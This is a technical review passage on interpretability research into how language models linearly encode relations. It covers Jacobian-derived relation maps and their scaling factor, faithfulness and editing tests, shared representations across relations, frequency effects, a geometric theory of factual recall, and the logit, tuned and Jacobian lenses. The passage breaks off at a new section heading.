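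*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the method works equally well with examples that the model answers incorrectly. Such examples still show how the output changes with the subject's vector.

### Why the matrix needs a scaling factor

The averaged map makes the differences between subjects too small. Hernandez and colleagues correct this by multiplying the matrix by a constant β, which is greater than 1:

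LRE(s) = βWs + b

They attribute the problem partly to normalization, which discards a vector's length both when a layer reads s and when the model decodes o. A Jacobian may then give the right direction of change but the wrong size. To measure the error, they moved in a straight line from one subject's vector to another's and compared the actual change in F with the change that W predicts. The actual change was 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and their capitals. These ratios probably overstate the error in the slope, because any change that W misses entirely also adds to the actual change.

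A toy model shows how this happens. Suppose a subject's vector is a single number x, and the model computes F(x) = x / √(1 + x²), which is the first coordinate of (x, 1) after scaling to length 1. An output above 0.5 means "Tokyo", one below −0.5 means "Rome", and anything in between means "Cairo". We fit the map on two subjects, x = 1 and x = −1, whose outputs are 0.707 and −0.707. The slope of F is 0.354 at both points. The offsets are 0.354 and −0.354. They average to zero, so the map is 0.354βx.

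| x | Model's output | Map with β = 1 | Map with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 (Cairo) | 0.07 (Cairo) | 0.14 (Cairo) |
| 0.6 | 0.51 (Tokyo) | 0.21 (Cairo) | 0.42 (Cairo) |
| 1 | 0.71 (Tokyo) | 0.35 (Cairo) | 0.71 (Tokyo) |
| 3 | 0.95 (Tokyo) | 1.06 (Tokyo) | 2.12 (Tokyo) |

Between −1 and 1, F rises by 1.414 over a distance of 2, so its average slope is 0.707. That is twice the slope at either subject, because the curve is steepest between them. With β = 2, the map is exact at both subjects. It still gives the wrong answer at x = 0.6, which is close to the boundary between two answers. At x = 3, its output is more than twice the true value, but the answer is right because only the top-ranked word counts.

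Scaling by β does not correct the approximation for every relation. If the model computed F(x) = x² instead, the slopes at 1 and −1 would be 2 and −2, which average to zero. The map would then return −1 for every subject, whatever the value of β.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain the need for β in a different way. They write the map as

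average of F(sᵢ) + β × average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The first term is the same for every subject. If β is too small, this term dominates, and the map gives nearly every subject the same answer. The toy model has this problem at β = 1. The average output of its two subjects is 0, which means "Cairo", and the map assigns "Cairo" to both. The formula also differs slightly from the original, because β also multiplies the Jacobian inside the offset. Raising β therefore stretches the differences between subjects without shifting their average, whereas in the original it usually shifts the average too.

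The best value of β varies. Hernandez and colleagues used one value per model, which was 2.25 for GPT-J. Merullo and colleagues fitted one per relation to avoid putting any relation at a disadvantage. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) found that 7 worked best for GPT-J on a different set of word pairs. β is therefore an empirical correction whose size the derivation does not predict.

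### Testing predictions and edits

Hernandez and colleagues tested their maps with two measures. One, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map's top-ranked token matches the model's. It measures agreement with the model rather than with the facts, although in this experiment the researchers kept only facts the model recalled correctly.

β strongly affects faithfulness. In GPT-J, average faithfulness was 0.17 at β = 0, where the map's output does not depend on the subject. It rose to 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.59 at β = 2.25, then fell slowly to 0.52 at β = 5.

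High faithfulness could still be a coincidence, in the sense that the map reads information that the model itself does not use. The second test, which Hernandez and colleagues call causality, therefore uses the map to compute an edit. Suppose that the model predicts "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens, with subject vectors s and s′ and output vectors o and o′. If the map is accurate for both, subtracting one equation from the other removes the offset:

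o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The second line gives the change to Miles Davis's vector that should make the model predict "guitar". Hernandez and colleagues add this change to the vector, let the remaining layers run as usual, and count the edit as a success if "guitar" becomes the top prediction. They leave out the factor 1/β because longer edits work better. A successful edit in GPT-J is therefore 2.25 times as long as the map implies, so its success is evidence for the direction the map gives but not for the distance.

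Inverting W directly does not work well either, because the inverse divides by W's singular values, so the smallest ones have the largest effect. For example, suppose W stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, and the desired change in the output is (1, 0.05). The exact inverse gives (0.5, 5). Almost all of this edit comes from the 0.05, which may be only approximation error. A low-rank pseudoinverse inverts only the directions with the largest singular values and ignores the rest, which gives (0.5, 0). For capitals, Hernandez and colleagues kept 68 directions of a possible 4,096. Over all relations in GPT-J, the number ranged from 17 to 243.

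### Results for 47 relations

The dataset contained 47 relations and about 11,000 subject–object pairs. Twenty-six relations were factual, such as "company headquarters", and the others covered common sense (the color of a fruit), grammar (the past tense of a verb) and social bias (the gender that people associate with an occupation). GPT-J gave the expected answer for about half the pairs, and the tests used only those pairs. The researchers repeated each measurement 24 times with different sets of eight examples. The table below shows a selection of the results.

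| Relation | Possible objects | Layer of s | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Person to university | 69 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 8 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
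| Person to father | 968 | 8 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Hernandez and colleagues found robust maps, with a faithfulness above roughly 0.6, for 48 percent of the relations. They also reported that the maps consistently beat random guessing, which is easy for relations with hundreds of possible objects but much harder for "occupation to gender", which has only two.

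The map for chief executives matched the model only 6 percent of the time, even though GPT-J had answered every one of those prompts correctly. So a model can know a fact without storing it in a form that this kind of map can read. (The next section discusses explanations for the differences between relations.)

On average, 81 percent of the edits worked. Edits succeeded more often than the map's predictions for almost every relation. This may be because the map has to replace all the remaining layers to be faithful, while an edit only has to push the subject's vector far enough in a suitable direction for the model's own layers to produce the intended output. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and the number of singular values for each relation to maximize successful edits. When they chose them to maximize faithfulness instead, the correlation between faithfulness and edit success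 across relations fell from 0.84 to 0.74.

The researchers compared the edits with ordinary activation patching, which replaces the whole vector for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens. This sets a practical upper limit on what an edit can do. For the relations they examined layer by layer, the computed edits succeeded about as often as the full replacement. They also tried inserting the final output vector for "guitar", or the word's vector from the unembedding matrix, at the subject's position. Neither behaved like the edits, so the edits do more than write the answer into the subject's vector. GPT-J could also continue a sentence fluently after an edit. For example, it mentioned Google Maps after an edit made Google the creator of Siri. But the researchers judged fluency only by reading examples, and they did not measure whether editing a musician's instrument also changes other attributes,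 such as nationality.

Results for the other two models were similar but not identical. The ranking of relations by faithfulness in GPT-J had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking in GPT-2 XL and 0.71 with that in LLaMA-13B, while the correlation between those two was only 0.58. The contrast between relations also appears in much newer models. In OLMo 3 7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87.5 percent for capitals and 7.5 percent for fathers, almost the same as in GPT-J. (They chose β and the layer using the same subjects on which they reported the scores, which may make these figures slightly too high.)

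Both tests check only the first token of the object, which can make the scores misleading. Many universities have names that begin with "University of", and only 37 of the 69 in the dataset have a unique first token in GPT-J's vocabulary. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo 3 7B for people's universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always produces "University" would count as faithful in those 54 cases without identifying any institution, so the score of 0.64 in the table is little evidence that the map recovers where people studied. The problem hardly affects capitals, and 26 of the 47 relations have no shared first tokens. It affects mothers and fathers most, but faithfulness for those relations is low even with this lenient scoring.

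Repeated answers cause a related problem even when every object has its own first token. If a model gives the same answer to every question, a map with W = 0 and the right offset has perfect faithfulness. Merullo and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the edit test, which such a map would fail. They also leave out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74 percent of its answers are Antarctica.

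### Comparison with simpler maps

Hernandez and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives to see which parts of it matter. Each alternative was less faithful to GPT-J than their method in all four categories of relations.

The simplest alternative treats F as the identity and multiplies the subject's vector by the unembedding matrix. Its low scores show that the object is usually not yet the top-ranked word in the result, as Geva and colleagues also found.

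A second alternative adds a fixed vector, the average of o − s over the examples. This resembles arithmetic with word vectors, in which adding the same vector leads from any country to its capital. It scores lower than the full map, so the matrix contributes something that a shift cannot. Xia and Kalita tested keeping the matrix and dropping the offset. On 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone reached a faithfulness of 90 percent in GPT-J, compared with 95 percent for the full map. On other relations it reached 40 percent, compared with 61 percent. The offset therefore matters little for grammar but much more for facts and meanings. Xia and Kalita also tested the relation between things and their colors in Llama 7B, in several languages. The matrix alone reached 19 percent, adding only the offset to the subject's vector reached 45 percent, and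 the full map reached 70 percent.

The third alternative fits a linear regression to the same eight pairs of subject and object vectors. The matrix has millions of entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the eight pairs perfectly. But a Jacobian measures how the output responds to a small change in every direction, including directions in which the eight subjects do not differ. The comparison shows that the Jacobian works better with a few examples, but not that it would still work better with more.

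Regression finds useful maps when it has more examples. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted affine maps to three quarters of the pairs for each relation in four newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They still had fewer pairs than dimensions, so they used ridge regression, which selects one solution by penalizing large matrix entries. They measured how much closer the map brought the remaining subjects' vectors to the direction of the correct object. Across 28 relations, this measure correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90.

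A relation can be linear even if the Jacobian method gives it a low score. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, the method missed some linear properties that a different probe detected. The method is also slow, taking about 30 minutes per relation for one layer.

The last alternative applies the Jacobian method to the subject's embedding before any layer has processed it. It performed much worse, which suggests that the map depends on attributes that the early layers add to the subject, not just on the word's identity.

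The seven example facts at the start of the prompt might also help, by making the model add the capital to the country's vector in advance. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues applied maps fitted on the longer prompts to subject vectors from prompts that contained only the subject. Faithfulness was similar. It also changed little when they reworded the relation. Four phrasings of the capital question gave scores between 0.84 and 0.87. The enriched vector therefore seems to contain the attribute before the model receives the question.

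The choice of layer matters more than the wording. For athletes and their sports, the map worked for vectors from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, after which faithfulness dropped sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers overwrite the subject's attributes to prepare for the next word, which in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of" is "plays". As evidence, they report that faithfulness kept rising in the later layers when they removed the words between the subject and the object, so that the sport came directly after the name. But without those words, the model predicts the sport at the subject's own last token, where a late vector is already close to the output, so a map to the output should work well there even if the later layers erase nothing. The drop could also have a simpler cause. Once attention heads have copied the sport to the end of the prompt, later changes to the subject's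 vector have little effect on the answer, and the Jacobian measures only that effect.

### The attribute lens

A map for one relation can also show where in a model an attribute is readable. The attribute lens of Hernandez and colleagues applies the map to the vector at every position and layer, multiplies each result by the unembedding matrix, and displays the top-ranked word. Bill Bradley, a former US senator, played basketball and studied at Princeton. Applied to the same set of vectors for the text "Bill Bradley was a", one lens displayed his sport and another his university. If the map is the identity, the attribute lens becomes the logit lens, which displays only the next word that each vector would predict.

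Hernandez and colleagues used the lens to look for facts that a model encodes but does not output. They wrote 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then leave the same sentence for the model to complete. Another 11,891 prompts stated the falsehood once and then instructed the model to repeat it exactly. They applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, such as "England", and checked how highly it ranked the true answer.

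| Prompt | Truth ranked first by the model | Truth ranked first by the lens | Truth in the model's top three | Truth in the lens's top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

For more than half of these prompts, the lens could decode the true object from the subject's vector even though the model was about to write the false one. The three-stage account of recall could explain this if enrichment adds "London" to the vector at "England" as usual, and the distraction acts later, when attention heads can copy "Oslo" from the earlier sentence. But the lens shows only that the fact is decodable. The experiment did not test whether "London" influenced what the model wrote.

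The lens also displays a word at every position, even where the relation makes no sense. For a token such as "was", the offset alone may put some university at the top of the list, so a displayed word counts as evidence only if the lens gives it a high probability. Each lens also needs its own map, so researchers have to decide in advance which relation to look for. The Jacobian lens removes this restriction by averaging over general text instead of one relation.

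## What the linear maps of relations capture, and when they fail

A linear map that takes the vector at "Japan" to "Tokyo" may capture the relation "capital of", or it may capture something coarser, such as "city that people associate with this country". Faithfulness often can't distinguish the two, because Tokyo fits both. Faithfulness also doesn't explain why these maps work well for capitals but badly for people's fathers.

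### Maps that work for several relations

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested what each relation's map captures by applying it to the subjects of every relation, not just its own. They used GPT-J and the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues had collected. Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, they trained the maps on known facts rather than deriving them from Jacobians, and compared predictions with the true object rather than the model's own answer.

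Most maps failed on every relation except their own, as they would if each captured only that relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another relation. Some of these overlaps come from spelling. For example, the map for a word's first letter also works for superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective.

The pattern was clearer in a larger set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps in meaning. The relations formed blocks within which one map could replace another, but maps swapped between unrelated blocks scored zero. "Country of a capital city" and "country of a food", for example, are both in a "country of X" block. Three maps for the gender people associate with occupations, degrees and character traits were also interchangeable, scoring about 0.65. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because always giving the more common of two answers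 scores at least 0.5. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract properties of the subject rather than specific relations. They found similar blocks in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX 20B.

If maps share properties, storing them together should take less space. In GPT-J, separate matrices for 47 relations have 47 × 4,096² entries, or about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, a set of small arrays that all the relations share. One array compresses the subject's vector to, say, 50 numbers, and another compresses a vector for the relation to 30. A core array of 50 × 30 × 50 entries combines the two into 50 new numbers, and a last array expands these to the full width of 4,096. This network has 4,096 × (50 + 30 + 50) + 75,000 parameters, or about 607,000.

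Networks with fewer than a million parameters were more faithful than the Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41. The comparison is uneven because the networks trained on many facts, while each Jacobian map used eight. On subjects held out from training, the networks averaged 0.42 on the larger set of relations, compared with 0.30 for always giving the relation's most common answer. Compression also worked on the original 47 relations, which overlap little, so shared properties can't be the only reason it works.

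Christ and colleagues then had the network produce maps for relations it had not trained on. Outside arithmetic, it succeeded only when the training set included a very similar relation. After training on arithmetic relations such as "plus 6", it produced maps for new ones with an average score of 0.96. Arithmetic relations form a regular series, so a map for "plus 7" can follow from those of its neighbors, but no such series connects relations like "capital of" and "father of".

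### What the matrix and the offset contribute

In the map βWs + b, only the matrix term βWs depends on the subject. If the matrix extracts a coarse property, the offset b may make the answer specific. The table uses invented scores to show how this could work for Australia.

| Word | Matrix term | Capital offset | Total | Largest-city offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
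| Sydney | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| kangaroo | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ottawa | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Toronto | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The matrix term is the same for both relations and favors anything Australian, while one offset favors capitals and the other favors large cities. The matrix term alone ranks "kangaroo" first, and each offset alone leaves an Australian city tied with a Canadian one. For both relations, adding the matrix term and the offset gives the right answer.

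Rohweder and colleagues tested this idea in OLMo 3 7B by swapping matrices between relations while keeping the offsets. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, so the correct answer for one relation is wrong for the other. They did the same with the sports and positions of 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Parts of the map | Capital (of 22) | Largest city (of 22) | Position (of 24) | Sport (of 24) |
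|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own matrix and offset | 12 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| Matrix from the paired relation | 12 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| Matrix from a question about currency | 6 | 5 | – | – |
| Offset alone | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

With the matrix for largest cities and the offset for capitals, the map still named 12 capitals. The offset therefore carries much of the information that specifies the relation. But the matrix isn't completely general, because the one for currencies worked only about half as well. This fits the view that matrices extract coarse properties, and that a matrix for cities suits capitals better than a matrix for currencies does.

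The complete map produced the correct capital for only 12 of the 22 countries, although the model itself was correct on all 22. The map's errors included Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland, each a city with strong links to the country.

For relations between forms of a word, by contrast, Xia and Kalita found that in GPT-J the matrix is nearly sufficient without any offset. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone reached a faithfulness of 56 percent in Llama 7B, compared with 68 percent for the full map. Methods that only add a vector could not reproduce these relations. The offset may matter less for word forms because a noun has only a few of them, whereas a country is associated with cities, foods and languages, and the offset has to select among these.

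### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

If the subject's vector determines much of the answer, we should be able to predict which relations will have faithful maps without using the relation. Rohweder and colleagues built the entity lens to do this. It is a variant of the Jacobian lens, which the next section explains.

The entity lens uses a neutral prompt, such as "Japan is known for". For several reference entities of the same type, in this case other countries, the researchers compute the Jacobian Jᵢ that links the vector at the entity's name in layer 17 to the final-layer vector at the end of the prompt. They then apply these Jacobians to the vector s of the country they want to examine, in one of two ways:

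noncontrastive lens = average of Jᵢs

contrastive lens = average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix gives a ranked list of words. The noncontrastive lens shows which words the model tends to produce about the entity. The contrastive lens subtracts what the entity has in common with the references, so for Russia it should rank "Kremlin" above "Europe".

To score a relation, Rohweder and colleagues asked the model the actual question and recorded its answer. They looked up the rank of that answer in the lens's list and took the median over all subjects. The median rank was about 7 for capitals and about 32,000 for chief executives. Across 28 relations, the contrastive lens's scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps.

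Other differences between the relations could explain this correlation, so the researchers checked three of them. Some relations have many subjects per answer, which makes guessing easier, but controlling for this raised the correlation slightly, to 0.76. Controlling for how common the answer words are had almost the same effect. Leaving out one type of subject at a time, such as people, gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80.

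Rohweder and colleagues also tested whether the lens reflects what the model readily says about an entity. They had the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the correct answer came up. The model named the country for 96 percent of cities, the capital for 29 percent of countries and the father for 11 percent of people. Across 14 relations, this share correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens ranked the correct answer in its top five. They therefore suggest that a relation is linearly decodable to the extent that the subject readily evokes the answer.

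The contrastive lens depends heavily on the choice of references. For French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when none of the eight references spoke French and 665 when all of them did, because the subtraction removes what the subject and the references share. The noncontrastive lens ranked the word between 55 and 82 with every set of references.

The correlation also varied across the seven models tested, from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.74 in OLMo 3 7B. In Qwen3 8B, the contrastive lens reached only 0.34 with the original prompt and 0.66 after the researchers added a line break at the start. The logit lens, which uses no Jacobian, did better in that model, at 0.79. So the evidence that the subject's vector predicts faithfulness is stronger than the evidence for reading it with the contrastive lens.

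### Few possible answers and uninformative first tokens

Faithfulness also depends on the range of possible answers. Among the relations that deviated most from the lens's prediction, the maps for the continents of landmarks and the genders of names were much more faithful than predicted. No name is "known for" its gender, but a map with only two possible answers can still often be right.

The maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives were less faithful than predicted. In these relations, nearly every subject has a different answer, from a list of hundreds. That can't fully explain the result, because countries also have different capitals, and the capital map is among the most faithful. But there are fewer capitals, and most are more famous than the fathers of the people in the dataset.

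Maps for universities also scored too high because the answers shared the first token "University". Maps for presidents' birth and election years seemed perfectly faithful until Rohweder and colleagues noticed that the first token of every answer was a space. When they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. Without this correction, the correlation between the lens and faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

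Sometimes the model seems to misidentify the subject. The dataset contains an actor named Rolf Thommessen, but the lens's top token for him is the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because the model associates the surname with a law firm known for its work on whistleblowing. The star "rho01 Cnc" evokes "machining", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. In such cases, a low score may reflect this error rather than a nonlinear relation.

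### Frequency in the training data

Merullo and colleagues traced differences between relations to the models' training data. The more often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in that data, the more often edits based on the relation's map succeeded, with a correlation of 0.82. Maps worked consistently once pairs appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo 1B.

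Accuracy and edit success don't match perfectly. For stars and their constellations, accuracy was 84 percent, but only 44 percent of the edits worked. Ambiguous names such as "rho01 Cnc" may be part of the reason.

Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo 3 7B. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with the number of documents that mention both subject and object, and 0.57 with the number that mention the object. The two studies used different measures of success, which could explain part of the gap. Rohweder and colleagues also counted only exact names, wherever in a document they appeared.

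The swapping experiment gives similar evidence within a single relation. The unaltered capital map was right for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 that the researchers added, which are rarer in text. Frequency and the entity lens may therefore measure two stages of one process. If a country and its capital often appear together in the training text, the model may learn to add the capital to the country's vector in an early layer, where both the lens and a linear map can recover it. But all of this evidence is correlational, because none of these studies trained models on texts that differ only in how often a fact appears.

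### Layers, phrasings and models

The evidence so far comes mostly from short facts about named entities. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* instead tests properties of whole sentences: their language, their tense, whether they express an opinion, and whether they are true. It trains a linear probe to predict, from a sentence's vector alone, the probability the model would assign to each answer if asked about the property. The probe needs no correct labels because it is trained to match the model's own probabilities.

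In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's top answer usually matched the model's for all four properties. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, it also usually matched for tense and truth, but less often for language (a score of 0.62, versus 0.98 in Llama). The probe could predict answers about language and tense from early layers, but it predicted answers about opinion and truth best from the middle layers. This resembles the way a subject's vector is gradually enriched.

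Phrasing mattered more in Gemma, the smaller model, than in Llama. When the researchers asked in Spanish or Italian what language a sentence was in, Gemma's scores fell by 12.5 points on average. In Llama, only Italian had a noticeable effect, of 6.7 points. Changing "true or false" to "valid or invalid" or "yes or no" in the truth question had little effect in Llama but a substantial one in Gemma, especially in early layers. A linear map may therefore fit one way of asking a question better than another.

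Differences between models raise the question of whether linearity belongs to what a model has learned or to how its weights happen to represent it. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, studied this mathematically. Let f(s) be the final-layer vector after a text s, and f(s, q) the vector after the same text followed by a question q. The question is linear if one matrix A and one offset a satisfy

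P f(s, q) = P (A f(s) + a)

for every text s, where P projects onto the directions that distinguish the possible answers. The authors proved that if two models give the same probabilities for the next token after every text, this property holds in both or in neither, under one main condition. The linear map must use only the parts of the vectors that affect the model's next-token scores.

To see why the condition matters, suppose that one model represents a text as (x, y) and another as (x, y³), and that both use only x, in the same way, to predict the next token. The two models make identical predictions, but a linear map can recover y only from the first model's vector. This difference matters if the correct answer to a later question depends on y.

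This result makes it less likely that linearity is an accident of one set of weights. But the theorem assumes two models that give exactly the same probabilities, which real models never do. It also concerns final-layer vectors, whereas the maps for capitals start from a middle layer. In that layer, the part of a vector that matters for a later question may have no effect on the next word.

### Subject vectors as sums of attributes

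*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why linear maps might exist. In this theory, the subject's vector already contains all the answers, and the MLP layer only selects one. A more common view treats the model's weights as a lookup table, where the subject's vector is an arbitrary label and the MLP layer stores the answer for every combination of subject and relation.

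In their construction, every entity has a code, a list of 1s and −1s. A subject's vector consists of the codes of its answers, one after another. Suppose that the code for Tokyo is (1, −1, 1) and the code for the yen is (−1, −1, 1). If relation 1 is "capital" and relation 2 is "currency", the vector for Japan is (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1). Attention adds the number of the relation in the question. For each entry v in block ℓ, when the question concerns relation j, the MLP layer computes

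max(0, v − 2|j − ℓ|) − max(0, −v − 2|j − ℓ|)

If ℓ = j, the result is v. If ℓ ≠ j, both terms are zero, because v is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1. For the question about the capital, the first block remains (1, −1, 1) and the second becomes (0, 0, 0). Adding the blocks gives the code for Tokyo.

Selecting a block is nonlinear when the relation can vary, but for a fixed relation it is just multiplication by a fixed matrix, so every relation has an exact linear map. With N subjects and R relations, the vectors need a width of only 6R log₂N + 1. The facts still take up space, but in the model's embeddings rather than its MLP weights.

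To see whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the models memorized all the facts at a width of 128. They needed a width of 512 when the subjects' vectors were frozen at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts. In the models with learned vectors, a separate linear map for each relation recovered nearly all the answers.

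The strongest evidence comes from a transfer test. The researchers froze a trained model, invented new random facts, and calculated the subject vectors that should represent them. Without further training, the MLP layer extracted many of the new answers correctly, which a lookup table of the old facts could not do.

Models that are too narrow also fail as the theory predicts. At a width of 48, accuracy was 59 percent, and in 84 percent of the errors the model gave the correct subject's answer for a different relation. If the errors were random, fewer than 1 percent would be of this kind.

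### Evidence from pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linear structure in five pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. For each relation, they trained an affine probe to turn the subject's vector into the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They scored the probes by the correct token's average 1/rank, which is 1 if the token always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. In the best layer, the average over models was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films.

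For people, the score was already 0.44 before the first layer, and the best layers were usually in the second half of the network. In another test, using Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the correct token ranked first in 53 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always giving the most common answer.

According to Ravfogel and colleagues, these results contradict Hernandez and colleagues, who had reported that subject vectors do not linearly encode the output embeddings of their attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the difference to using more examples and a training objective that ignores vector length. They also consider their target more demanding than the final-layer vector that Hernandez and colleagues used. But both studies multiply the predicted vector by the unembedding matrix and check which token ranks highest, so the targets differ less in practice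 than they seem to. The more important difference is that a probe trained on hundreds of facts can detect information that a Jacobian misses, but may also detect information that the model doesn't use. Ravfogel and colleagues tested causal effects only in their small models.

In the theory, as in the other studies, a subject's vector contains many attributes before the model processes the relation. The theory fits less well with the swapping experiment, where the capital map worked just as well with the matrix for largest cities. This suggests that the two relations share much of their representation. If they occupied separate blocks, the matrix for largest cities would extract Sydney from Australia's vector, whatever the offset. The mismatch may arise because the theory assumes unrelated random facts, while real relations overlap. Separate blocks are unnecessary if the model can reuse "city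 in this country" for several questions. The groups of interchangeable maps in GPT-J also suggest that relations share representations.

The theory also doesn't explain why the map for fathers fails even when the model answers correctly. Perhaps the father's name is linearly present in the person's vector and the Jacobian method misses it. Or perhaps later layers look the name up after the model has processed the question, so no linear map could extract it from the earlier vector. The probes can't distinguish these possibilities, because the relations they covered for people included birthplace, occupation and religion, but not parents.

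### Chains of relations

Ravfogel and colleagues extend their theory to questions that chain several relations, such as "the mother of the wife of x". The vector at "sushi" may contain the code for Japan, but the capital, Tokyo, is an attribute of Japan. To answer in one pass, the model must either look up Japan's attributes in a later layer or store Tokyo in the vector for sushi in advance. The table shows what their constructions require for a chain of k relations, up to constant factors.

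| Method | Layers | Vector width | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each step in the MLP layers | k | k + log N + log R | N × R |
| Store the answers to all chains in the subject's vector | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Write down each intermediate answer | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

Storing every answer in advance quickly becomes impractical. With 16 relations there are 256 possible chains of two and 65,536 possible chains of four. The researchers also proved a lower bound: a model that answers every chain correctly without writing intermediate steps needs either very wide vectors or many attention and MLP parameters. (For vectors of medium width, a gap remains between the bound and the best known construction.)

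Writing down the intermediate answer avoids this problem. Once the model has written "Japan", the next pass starts with Japan's embedding, which contains its capital. Each step is then as easy as answering a question about a single fact.

Experiments with 2,048 subjects and a width of 256 followed this pattern. Models that wrote intermediate answers were almost perfect even with 16 relations and chains of four. Without them, accuracy fell sharply with more relations and longer chains. But all these models had only one layer, while the constructions for direct answers use one layer per step, so the experiments don't show that a deeper model would fail. The facts were also random, which is the hardest case because no fact helps to predict another. Real facts have more structure, so a pretrained model may not need to store every chain separately.

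## Reading intermediate layers in words

Later layers keep changing the vector at "sushi", so the direction that represents Japan in a middle layer may differ from the one that the unembedding matrix uses for "Japan". Simply multiplying the middle-layer vector by the unembedding matrix could therefore miss "Japan" even when the vector represents it. Researchers first need to map the vector from the middle layer's coordinates to those of the final layer.

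A lens combines such a map with the unembedding matrix to produce a ranked list of words. Let h be the vector at one position after a given layer, and let u be the vector that the unembedding matrix assigns to a word. The three best-known lenses all use the formula

score of the word = u · norm(Mh + b)

where norm is the model's final normalization. They differ only in the matrix M and the offset b.

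| Lens | M | b | Origin of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity | 0 | No fitting |
| Tuned lens | Trained matrix | Trained offset | Training to match the model's own predictions |
| Jacobian lens | Average Jacobian | 0 | Derivatives of the model, averaged over general text |

### Three maps for one vector

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves the vector unchanged. It shows what the model would predict if all later layers added nothing to the residual stream. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, where the remaining layers add little, but less so in early layers.

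For example, suppose that a model of width 2 has the unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "Japan" and (0, 1) for "rice". The vector at "sushi" after a middle layer is (1, 3), and the later layers swap the two coordinates. The logit lens gives "Japan" a score of 1 and "rice" a score of 3. A lens whose matrix also swaps the coordinates turns the vector into (3, 1) and ranks "Japan" first. (Normalization would scale both scores equally.)

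Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer, they trained M and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's own next-token probabilities at the same position. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the target at "sushi" is a continuation such as "originated", and the target at "is" is "Tokyo", so the training does not reward "Japan" at either position.

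The Jacobian lens instead scores words by the effect of small changes to a middle layer. If a small increase along some direction in that layer makes the model more likely to write "Japan", now or later, that direction counts toward the score for "Japan". Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

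*J-Space* (2026), an introduction to the method, applies the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

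### Describing a vector with a second prompt

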